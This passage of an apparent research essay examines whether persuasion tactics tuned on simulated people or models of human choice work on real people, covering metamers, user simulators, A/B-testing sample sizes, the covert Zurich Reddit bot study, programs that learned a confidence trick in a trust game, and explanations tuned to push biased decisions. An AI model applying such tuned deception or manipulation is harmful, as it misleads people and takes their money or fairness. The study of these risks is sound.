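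Developers often try to prevent covariate shift by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its original output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. A model can write ordinary pitches 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, a pitch that the simulation overrates by 1,000 points. The average score rises by 10 points, although the output has barely changed overall. The measured drift can be made arbitrarily small if the model writes fewer of these pitches and the simulation overrates each one by more.

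An experiment on language models shows that searching for errors can reveal ones that are hard to see in ordinary text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models gave the sentences. The models ranged from simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, a predecessor of today's chatbots. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

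The researchers then searched Reddit for controversial pairs of sentences, where one model strongly favoured the first sentence and another the second. Six of the nine models now predicted people's choices significantly worse than other people's answers did. These were still natural sentences, so selection alone exposed the errors. The researchers also created new controversial sentences by replacing words one at a time, and on these the three weakest models did far worse than guessing. GPT-2 did best overall, but even it preferred "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" to a fairly normal sentence that all ten people chose.

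In a further test, people saw an original Reddit sentence and a rewritten version to which a model assigned at least as high a probability, and chose the one they would more expect to encounter. They tended to choose the original, whichever of the nine models was used. For someone tuning text, this is probably the most worrying of the results, since the sentence became less natural to people without any drop in its score. But an unusual sentence can still be persuasive.

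A more recent chatbot experiment found a large gain in simulation that disappeared with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of an AI assistant in conversations with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on what real users had typed to chatbots. Other language models scored the conversations.

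Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study of 283 people working on writing tasks, participants preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. For the assistant trained with the more realistic user, the figure was 58.1%. The same judges scored both assistants during training, so errors by the judges alone can't explain why only one assistant improved with people.

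Suh and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. Role-playing models write orderly, cooperative messages, while real users are vague, leave things out and get annoyed. An assistant that has practised only with role-playing models hasn't learned to deal with real users. The simulated conversations themselves differed from real ones, whereas in the headphone example the search moved away from the data. A larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant's results in an automated test based on real users' requests, but a larger simulated user trained on human messages did. The experiment trained assistants to be helpful, and a manipulative tactic might depend more or less than helpfulness does on realistic replies.

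### Images that only a network recognises

Experiments on perception show that much of what produces the desired response in a network means nothing to people. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a natural one. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by recording a network's response to a photograph at one stage of its processing, then adjusting the pixels of a random-noise image until the network responded in almost the same way. If the photograph showed a dog, the network also classified the new image as a dog.

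People often could not recognize the metamers. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, images matched to an early stage of processing usually looked much like the original, but those matched to the last stages often looked like static, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing. Results were similar for recorded speech, where people tried to identify a word from a list of 793 and mostly failed when the metamer matched a late stage.

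These networks had been among the best available predictors of brain activity, so a stand-in can predict people's responses to natural inputs well and still accept a vast number of inputs that people would reject. The score does not steer a search away from those inputs. Feather and colleagues started from noise, while a seller's language model starts by writing readable English, and this difference probably matters. People recognised the metamers more often when Feather and colleagues added a constraint that favoured smooth images, but still much less often than photographs. Adversarial training, which had made networks better stand-ins in other experiments, also helped but did not close the gap.

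*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a different search, which looked for large changes that did not affect the network's response. For late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised the second kind of image far more often, even though those images differed more from the original photograph. So some of the nonsense in metamers may also come from how researchers search for them.

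Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a stricter test that kept the search close to natural images. They used four adversarially trained networks and an image generator trained on photographs. For each of 1,008 images, they searched for a picture that one network confidently put in one category, such as lion, and another put in a different one, such as race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories with no time limit.

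Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. An average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and a participant's answer had to match one of them. It is more informative that none of the four was clearly better than the others at predicting people's answers. Another 17 networks, which were not used in the search, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The search could not have selected for errors unique to those 17 networks, so the 14-point gap must come from errors they share with the four or from how unusual the images are.

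These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, who used adversarially trained networks to change what people saw in most of their pictures. But Reznik and colleagues deliberately searched for disagreement, whereas a seller searches for high scores, and many high-scoring pitches may also work on people. Controversial images and sentences show that a search can find a stand-in's errors, but not how often an ordinary search for high scores will find them.

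### What can work on both a network and a person

In online debates about adversarial examples, some commenters argue that if an input can transfer only by using features that anything would learn in order to interpret the same world well, then inputs that transfer to people should look like ordinary rhetoric or optical illusions. On this view, a meaningless string of words that takes control of the reader would be very unlikely.

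The research on metamers supports this. Feather and colleagues found that other networks, like people, usually couldn't recognise late-stage metamers of standard networks, and that the metamers other networks did recognise were largely the ones people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested the idea more directly by generating metamers that matched several networks at once. With a suitable search method, this could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even for late stages, where metamers of a single network remained unrecognisable. In text, invented evidence, false urgency and flattery would presumably be among the features that influence both people and different stand-ins.

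But people may not notice a shared feature. Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight bias with their faintest pixel changes, which counts against the idea that everything that transfers will look familiar.

The argument is also weaker when the stand-in resembles people more closely. An image network and a human brain have very different histories, but a simulated audience learned from human writing, and a fitted behavioural model learned from human choices. Either could pick up a weakness specific to people that nobody has described. The FAR.AI essay suggests that people may also have adversarial examples, but that these are harder to find because human experiments are expensive and researchers can't inspect a brain as they can a network.

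Even if the argument is right about the form of the threat, it is little help in judging the size. Swindlers have always relied on ordinary language, and some of their victims lose their savings. A familiar form may even make a manipulative message harder to stop. A filter could block a sales pitch for headphones that is full of nonsense words without any information about headphones, but someone has to check whether a laboratory test took place to catch a false claim about it.

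The simulation's errors should also matter least for familiar tactics, because human writing contains many examples of those tactics. If the correlation is 0.85 for familiar pitches and 0.3 for strange ones, then 72% of the simulated gain is real for familiar pitches and 9% for strange ones. A seller who kept the search close to normal sales language would see smaller gains in simulation but might sell more headphones.

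## The view that access to real people is the limit

A seller who can watch real shoppers doesn't have to trust the simulation. If the simulated customers overrate a pitch, the seller will see poor sales and can try another. On this view, the number of informative trials a manipulator can run on real people matters more than the quality of the simulation, and people are fairly safe because such trials are slow, expensive and change the people who take part.

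### Nobody can reset a person

The program that learned to beat KataGo at Go trained against a frozen opponent. It could lose a thousand games, make one small change and try again, because the opponent did not learn from the games. Some commenters in online discussions of the result suggest that a similar trick might work against a human champion, but that finding it would require playing the champion thousands of times and wiping their memory after each game.

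A failed trial can also spoil later ones, because people talk to each other. A shopper who catches a false claim about battery life may post a review that makes the next thousand readers suspicious, even if they never saw the pitch.

Swindlers have experimented on people for centuries without finding words that work on everyone, but each can try few variations in a lifetime, so this is only weak evidence that no such words exist. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why the number of attempts might matter. It treats persuasion by information as a mathematical problem and proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Adopting the message is easy once someone else supplies it. The proof concerns the hardest cases of an abstract problem, so it doesn't show that good sales pitches are hard to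 find. But if searching is the hard part of persuasion, a simulation that makes searching much easier removes a real obstacle.

### How many people a search needs

Suppose the ordinary pitch sells headphones to 50% of shoppers and a better one would sell them to 52%. The number of shoppers who must see each version to detect the difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

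where p₁ and p₂ are the two sales rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is about 9,800. Testing 1,000 versions therefore takes nearly 10 million people. If a simulation first cuts the field to 10, about 98,000 are enough.

Academic experiments are much smaller than either search. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used 19,145 participants to compare seven language models with one another and with campaign advertisements.

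The number of people a test needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. Halving the difference between versions quadruples the number. Testing a pitch that raised sales from 50% to 60% would take fewer than 400 shoppers per version. Limited access therefore protects people mainly against tactics that are only slightly more effective. A small test would reveal a tactic with a very large effect, but someone would have to think of trying it.

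Testing many versions also produces false winners. If 1,000 pitches were no more effective than the ordinary one, about 25 would still appear significantly better by luck. Keeping the overall chance of a false winner near 5% would take about 17,000 people per version when testing 10 versions, and about 30,000 per version when testing 1,000.

These figures exaggerate the value of the simulation, however, because the seller wants a good pitch and doesn't need proof about each one. With a limited number of shoppers, the seller can test fewer pitches, give each a smaller sample and keep whichever sells best. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts whose real effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the simulation's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with those effects. The expected gains over an average draft are then roughly as follows:

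| Shoppers available | Test | Gain if chance picks the drafts to test (points) | Gain if the simulation picks them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 1.9 |
| 9,800 | 20 drafts, 490 shoppers each | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 98,000 | 100 drafts, 980 shoppers each | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Even this mediocre simulation helps a seller who can also test on people, and it helps more when fewer people are available. It still greatly overstates the gain from its top-ranked pitch, but the seller no longer relies on that prediction. The simulation only has to shortlist pitches that are better than average. If the shortlisted pitches are no better than average, the seller does about as well as with a random shortlist. The simulation does harm only if it tends to rank worse pitches higher.

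### Using many people instead of resetting one

A manipulator may not need to reset anyone. Online companies routinely run A/B tests, which randomly show each visitor one of two versions. Because the two groups are alike on average, the company can attribute a difference in sales to the versions. A shop with a million visitors a day could show each of 1,000 pitches to its 9,800 readers in ten days, without showing anyone more than one. For a shop of that size, access to people is hardly a limit, and the simulation mostly saves time.

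This works much less well for influence that builds up over a long relationship. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

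Someone might find a better stealth strategy by tuning, but testing candidates on people would be slow. A simple comparison of two strategies whose effects differ by 0.034 standard deviations needs about 13,600 people per strategy. Measuring everyone's views beforehand would reduce that number, but each round would still last eight weeks, so a manipulator could complete about six rounds a year. A simulated user could get through eight weeks of conversation much faster.

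Someone who wants to influence a rare kind of person, such as a finance minister, also has few similar people to practise on, and the public may be a poor substitute. One-off decisions, such as a referendum or the sale of a company, pose a similar problem because the result comes too late to try anything else.

In all these cases the manipulator has to rely more on the simulation and has fewer chances to discover the simulation's mistakes. The quality of the simulation therefore matters most where testing on real people is hardest, while an online shop, which can easily test on its customers, can manage with a crude simulation.

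### Tuning, testing and refitting

Tests on people also produce data that can improve the simulation. The seller tunes pitches on the simulation, tests a shortlist on real shoppers, refits the simulation to their responses and repeats. Each round adds data the simulation lacked about how people respond to the kinds of pitch the tuning has started to produce.

Suppose the simulation that overrates pitches with 40 technical details predicts that such a pitch will sell to 70% of shoppers, but it actually sells to 35%. A test on 50 shoppers has a standard error of about 7 points, so it will easily expose the mistake. Once the simulation is refitted, the search might choose a pitch with 12 details, with predicted sales of 60% and real sales of 54%. The next round might choose six details, with a prediction of 57% and real sales of 56%. The early rounds need fewer shoppers because the errors are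 larger, while detecting the one-point error in the third round takes thousands.

Whether the process finds the best pitch depends on which pitches the seller tests. If shoppers' tastes stay fixed and the seller keeps giving every pitch on a fixed list more trials, the measured sales rates will converge on the true ones. This is not guaranteed if the seller tests only the pitches with the highest predicted sales. Those tests correct the simulation when an overrated pitch fails with real shoppers, but an underrated pitch may never be tested, so its predicted sales can stay too low. The process may then settle on a mediocre pitch even though the predictions match sales for every pitch tested. Good search methods avoid this by sometimes testing pitches whose predicted sales are uncertain.

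Dezfouli and colleagues went through the process only once, as did Tuckute and Fedorenko, so their experiments don't show how much further rounds would have added. Shoppers' tastes may also change, especially if the pitches mislead them.

### Do people learn to resist?

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist bad advice. Most of them chatted with a partner who argued for one of the two possible answers to each question. The partner was either one of 354 people, who earned money when the quiz taker followed their advice, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

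When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Counting right and wrong advice together, Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. Its success rate with wrong answers fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Its success rate with right answers didn't fall significantly, and neither did the human persuaders'. In a follow-up, the success rate of another language model, DeepSeek v3, fell by 1.29 points per question when it argued for wrong answers.

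Liu and colleagues also compared compliance before and after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued against it. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before and 60.5% after, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%). This suggests that the difference for Claude isn't simply because people who resist once are more sceptical. The analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

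In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people found out they had received bad advice. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

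In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. Its success rate rose to 61% on the fifth, probably because Jones and colleagues had picked a question on which the student had little confidence. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and on the last question the assistant that had given four wrong answers was about as persuasive (89%) as the one that had given four right answers (90%).

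A third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned the feedback and gave the assistant a harder final task, which was to talk students out of the correct answer in which they had been most confident. Among students who could converse with the assistant and received feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right until then and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference.

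The decline that Liu and colleagues found may still be compatible with the lack of learning in the second experiment. A fall of 1.58 points per question is only about 6 points over five questions. Jones and colleagues had 35 students in the group with the always-wrong assistant and no feedback, far too few to detect a change of that size. Confidence could also partly replace feedback, since someone who is sure of an answer can recognise bad advice about it.

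These results mean that a seller who tests a misleading pitch on new customers may overestimate how well it will work on returning ones. A shopper who buys the headphones soon finds out whether the battery lasts as long as advertised. Someone misled about a historical or political claim may never find out, and so have little reason to become more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people can also prepare in advance.

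### The Zurich experiment

Research ethics normally requires consent, whereas a manipulator wouldn't warn people that a test was under way. Jones and colleagues' consent form mentioned that the study involved deception, and the instructions told students to think critically about the advice. Such warnings may make people more careful than they would be in ordinary life.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 and chose not to ask for consent. The forum has almost four million members. People post an opinion there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

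The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes a procedure much like the seller's. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, and a language-model judge ranked them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before a semi-automated account posted it. In one condition, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In the last, the researchers used a model they had trained further on replies that had earned deltas.

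After excluding posts that their authors later deleted, the researchers had 478 observations. Replies earned a delta 17% of the time in the basic condition, 18% in the condition with personal information and 9% in the condition with a model trained on past successes. Ordinary members' replies earned one about 3% of the time.

These rates are high, but they don't show what the tournament contributed, because no condition posted a randomly chosen draft. The poor result for the model trained on past successes suggests that imitating what people once approved of isn't a reliable way to persuade them. That comparison is confounded, though, because this condition used one underlying model and the others used three. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, unlike the people in Kalla's stealth condition, who barely changed their views.

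The experiment also shows that a search can quickly run out of people. If personal information really raises the rate from 16.8% to 18%, detecting the improvement would require about 15,700 posts per condition. At 478 usable posts every four months, comparing just those two conditions would take about 22 years.

Shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other members without stopping it from posting, also hindered the experiment. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers tried to launch were shadow-banned within two weeks. Reddit later improved its automated detection, according to a spokesperson cited in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Forum members seem to have noticed much less, since the researchers report that none suggested that AI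 had written the replies.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Some replies had posed as the words of invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The false identities are an ethical problem, and they also make the results harder to interpret, because they may have persuaded people as much as the arguments did. Ho reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but that its advice wasn't binding.

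According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university at first defended the project, saying it gave important insights and posed minimal risks. It also formally warned the principal investigator. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process.

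The researchers argued that studies with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on its members. This method avoids deceiving anyone on the forum, but the people who wrote the posts never see the new replies, so it can't show whether those replies would have changed their minds.

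## Do tactics learned on models of human choice work on people?

The Zurich experiment on Reddit couldn't show what selecting among drafts had added. Experiments with simple games are easier to interpret because the researchers know what data the stand-in learned from and what the search was designed to achieve, and they can count what new players do. The stand-ins also have the unusual advantage of having learned from people playing the same game.

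### A network that plays like a person

In Dezfouli and colleagues' two-option task, a hidden opponent tried to steer the player towards one option, the target, but had to assign 25 rewards to each. The simulated player was a network that summarised the player's history in ten numbers, updated them after each trial and used them to predict the next choice.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is the sum over all recorded choices of

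−log(probability the network gave to the choice the person made)

If the network gave the choice actually made a probability of 0.8, the trial adds about 0.22 to the loss. If it gave 0.2, the trial adds about 1.61, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the network small to limit covariate shift, since a small network is less likely to make wild predictions about situations missing from its data.

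The opponent is a separate program that receives the ten numbers, the network's predicted choice, the trial number and the count of rewards it has already placed on each side before each trial. It then places a reward on the target, the other option, both or neither. A reward can influence choices many trials later, so the program learned to estimate how many times the target would be chosen over the rest of the game after each possible move.

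Most of what the program learned concerns what the player sees. Players find out only whether the option they chose had a reward, so a reward on the other option doesn't draw them away from the target, the option the program steers players toward, unless they choose that other option. In simulated games, the program often opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other option's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. It also spaced out the target's rewards to save some for later, and briefly gave them more often if the player switched away. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other option. With these players, the program put a reward on the other option just after each try, when they were unlikely to choose it again.

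Each reward the player sees in this game is real, but the player sees a biased sample of the evidence that makes one of two equally rewarded options look better. A sensible player could draw the wrong conclusion. That may be one reason the tactics work on people, since hiding evidence should mislead almost any learner that relies on what it has seen.

### How much carried over to new players

The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network, but the transfer ratio of about 0.76 is uncertain because of sampling error. The results of the experiment by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between players. If the new players varied as much, the true average for people could plausibly lie between about 67% and 73%, and the ratio between about 0.66 and 0.86.

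A test on artificial players helps to explain the shortfall. Dezfouli and colleagues ran their whole procedure on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each option's value and updates the chosen one after every trial:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 for an option rises to 0.6 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.4 after no reward. The player usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The researchers fitted a network to 1,000 artificial players of this kind and trained a program against the network. The program drew 73.8% of the network's choices to the target and 73.4% of the choices of the Q-learning players themselves. The ratio is 0.98, so the program had learned almost nothing that worked only on the network.

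The method can transfer almost perfectly when the target is simple and the training data come from the same kind of player. The 6.4 points lost with people could therefore come from testing a different group of recruits, or from people being harder to imitate.

Luck in choosing the program probably explains little of the loss. Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 training settings at nine stages each and kept the program with the best average score over 2,000 simulated games. Choosing the best of 162 programs inflates the winner's score, but averages over that many games are so precise that the inflation should be about one point at most.

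The training data also suited the test unusually well. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* explains that the contest's organisers had released games from people who played under many fixed schedules. Every schedule had to place 25 rewards on each side. None of these games included an opponent that reacted to the player's choices, but they had the same length, options and number of rewards as the test. Simulated shoppers are rarely trained on data that matches their test so closely.

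### Tuning on the wrong player

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested each program on the network the other had trained against. The table shows how often each network chose the target.

| Program tuned on | Tested on the network fitted to people | Tested on the network fitted to Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

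Against the human-fitted network, the program tuned on Q-learning achieved about 31% of the gain above 50% that the program tuned on that network did. In the reverse test, the share was about 22%. Some of each program's tactics must therefore work on both kinds of player. Readers of the main paper could think the 55.2% came from Q-learning itself, but Dezfouli and colleagues specify in the supplement that it came from a network trained on Q-learning's choices.

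*From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced the contest, had reported a similar result in simulations. A fixed schedule tuned on a Q-learning player drew 64% of that player's choices to the target, and an adaptive program drew 70%. When the schedule and program were tuned on CATIE, a different model of choice, they drew only 53% and 52% of the Q-learning player's choices. That was no better, and possibly worse, than the 55% drawn by a naive schedule that put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other side's at the end.

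When the contest later compared schedules on people, one based on CATIE significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025). Different teams may have designed these schedules, so some of the difference could reflect skill. But the result agrees with the simulations' main point, that a search works much better with a good model of the player.

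It also complicates the advice to check a tuned input on a second simulation, because a disagreement between two simulations shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. Someone who had tested the organisers' CATIE schedule on a Q-learning player would have seen 53% and probably discarded the schedule, although CATIE turned out to be the better guide to people.

### Inducing mistakes and exploiting trust

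Dezfouli and colleagues tested their method on two more tasks. In one, which measures lapses of attention, a player presses a key whenever a common shape appears and holds back when a rare shape appears, which happens on 35 of 350 trials. The program could only reorder the shapes, and it did so without seeing the player's responses (an open-loop tactic). In the two-option task and the trust game described below, the program adapted to the player's responses as it went (a closed-loop tactic).

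The researchers fitted a network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. When 139 new people saw the same shapes in the program's order, they made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made in random order. The program put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where players made mistakes more often, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert to them.

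This comparison has a better baseline than the two-option task because real people played the untuned version, in which the order was random. However, those players appear to be the ones whose data trained the network. If so, the researchers did not assign people to the two orders at random, and differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The analysis also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors. If the tuned order pushed some people over that limit, the true effect was larger.

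The trust game is closer to everyday manipulation. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and can send some to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to return. If the player sends 10 units, the partner receives 30. If the partner returns half, the player finishes the round with 25 units and the partner with 15. Both can gain this way, but the partner can also keep everything.

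Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people repeatedly send money to a partner that returned random amounts. Players tended to send more after a generous repayment. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices and trained two programs to play the partner against it. One tried to earn as much as possible, and the other tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. With new people (209 for the first program and 155 for the second), each program did significantly better at its own goal than the random partner had, though slightly worse than in simulation.

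The profit-seeking program returned a lot in the early rounds, then sharply cut its repayments and kept everything in the last round. If a player was cautious at first, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. This confidence trick emerged from the search, without being programmed in, because early generosity increased the program's profit. Real players responded much as the network had predicted. They earned a cent for each unit, so the program was taking small amounts of real money.

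A random partner is easy to beat, though. It returns half on average, so it keeps 1.5 units for each unit the player sends. A partner that always returned a quarter would keep 2.25 units, 50% more, if players went on sending the same amounts. Comparing the program with such a fixed rule would have shown how much the learned timing added. The experiment shows that the program could profit from people, but doesn't establish that it needed a simulation to do so.

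### Mathematical models against intuition

The Choice Engineering Competition used the two-option task to test whether choices can be steered better with mathematical models than with psychological principles. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the model-based approach was the most successful. Hebrew University reports that the winning schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including inertia and exploration.

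Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their hand-made rule, RaCaS, beat every other entry in the same contest. This and the model-based schedule's win can both be true, because the contest had two tracks that the organisers had planned to judge separately. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole sequence of rewards in advance. In the dynamic track, which RaCaS entered, a program could place each reward in response to the player's earlier choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier version of the organisers' paper as an account of the static track, so the model-based schedule appears to have won only among fixed schedules.

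The hand-made rule beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points in one version and 2 to 7 in the other. Both versions drew about 70% of choices to the target, so the best fixed schedule must have drawn about 65%.

The same team also entered fixed schedules designed by hand. In *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post about the contest, they report roughly 64% for their best one, not significantly different from the winner of the static track. But Hebrew University reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition alone. Both could be right if the winner was clearly better than most of the intuitive schedules but not clearly better than the best one.

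Approximate figures are available for all four combinations if the program by Dezfouli and colleagues, which did not compete, is included. Each figure is the share of real people's choices that went to the target.

| | Designed by hand | Tuned on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 64% | 65% |
| Adapts to the player | 69.8% | 70% |

Reacting to the player seems to add about five points, while tuning on a model seems to add one point or less over the best hand-made design.

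Steering also reduced players' rewards. RaCaS players collected about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have by choosing at random, while players who faced the other entries collected at least 28.6 on average. The organisers assigned players to entries at random, so this is cleaner evidence of a loss than the comparison between RaCaS players who split their choices evenly and those who did not. But every entry was trying to steer its players, so the figures don't show how much people would have collected with no opponent.

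### Does the simulation deserve credit for the 70%?

The table suggests that the simulation was unnecessary for the result. The trained program gained 20 points over an even split and about 6 points over a good hand-designed fixed schedule, but almost nothing over a good hand-designed adaptive rule. The samples are too small to rule out a difference of about three points between the program and the adaptive rule.

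But RaCaS was a demanding comparison. It had won the contest, and its designers had in effect done a little tuning on real people, who could explain what they were thinking. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the designers got the idea while colleagues clicked through hundreds of trials and kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The team then refined the rule in further internal tests.

The simulation may therefore have helped by replacing expertise and pretesting. Dezfouli and colleagues needed recorded games from 484 people, but they didn't need a theory about why people prefer one option, or anyone to play during the search. This could matter to an attacker even if the final effect is no larger, because the same method produced tactics for three different tasks, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues would need a new idea for each.

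The search may also have missed the kind of pattern that RaCaS relies on, which gradually becomes harder. At first, every second choice of the target earns a reward, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. The pattern stops if the player tries the other side and resumes only when the player returns. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people like to discover and confirm such patterns, but they acknowledge a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the result.

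Q-learning keeps only a running estimate of value, so it can't detect that rewards arrive on every third choice. A recurrent network could learn to detect this, but only if its data contained enough people reacting to regular patterns. The tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues describe mostly involve hiding rewards, as RaCaS does, but none resembles its growing intervals. Playing RaCaS against their network would be informative. If the network chose the target much less than 70% of the time, it would lack a weakness that people have, and searching that network for tactics would not reliably reveal the weakness. A simulation's errors can therefore protect people as well as waste a manipulator's effort.

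A search starting from the hand-made rule might do better than either method alone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call several of their design choices arbitrary and expect that adjusting them would increase the effect.

### Explanations tuned to mislead

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tuned the explanations that accompany an AI system's advice, which are closer to a message that someone reads than reward schedules are. In one task, a system predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime and showed how much each fact, such as the defendant's age or number of earlier offences, counted for or against that prediction. A person saw both and made the final judgment. The other tasks were guessing someone's income, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text.

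Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task. Its inputs were the facts of the case, the system's prediction and the explanation. Across tasks, it correctly predicted 65% to 79% of the decisions it had not seen. Each decision had only two possible answers, so the network is a fairly crude stand-in for people.

An explanation of this type is a list of numbers, so the researchers could tune it in small steps along a gradient, as with an image. They started from random numbers and adjusted them until the network predicted the answer they wanted. The numbers still had to have a total that favoured the system's prediction, so that the explanation would not openly contradict the advice. The researchers did not need access to the system that made the prediction.

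They chose answers that would create discrimination, for example by pushing people to judge that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, whatever the facts. They then tested the explanations on new people and measured how far error rates differed between the groups, including how often people wrongly predicted a new crime for white and Black defendants.

In each task, between 65 and 92 people saw the tuned explanations. Others saw the same cases and predictions with explanations from SHAP or LIME, two standard tools. The tuned explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally did not notice anything wrong with the explanations. Li and Yin also tuned explanations to help people decide correctly, and these improved performance on most of the tasks.

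This is a clearer case of deception than the reward games, because the explanations misrepresented why the system had made its prediction. It also shows that a crude model of human choice can be good enough to find tactics that work on people. The training data probably helped, because Li and Yin had included explanations in which they randomly hid some facts or exaggerated their importance. The network was therefore trained on people's responses to distorted explanations before the search produced any.

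SHAP and LIME are honest explanations, so comparing the tuned explanations with them mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of being misled at all. Explanations made from the random numbers that started the search would have been a useful control, because people who receive a meaningless explanation may fall back on stereotypes, which could also make their decisions less fair. Another possible control is explanations edited by hand to mislead. Li and Yin cite earlier work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who used such edits to mislead people about whether to trust an AI system, for instance by hiding sensitive features.

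### An assistant that chooses when to lie

*Learning to Lie* tested tuned deception on groups of three students working with an AI assistant. Each group answered 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, the students gave their own answers, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, then learned the correct answer.

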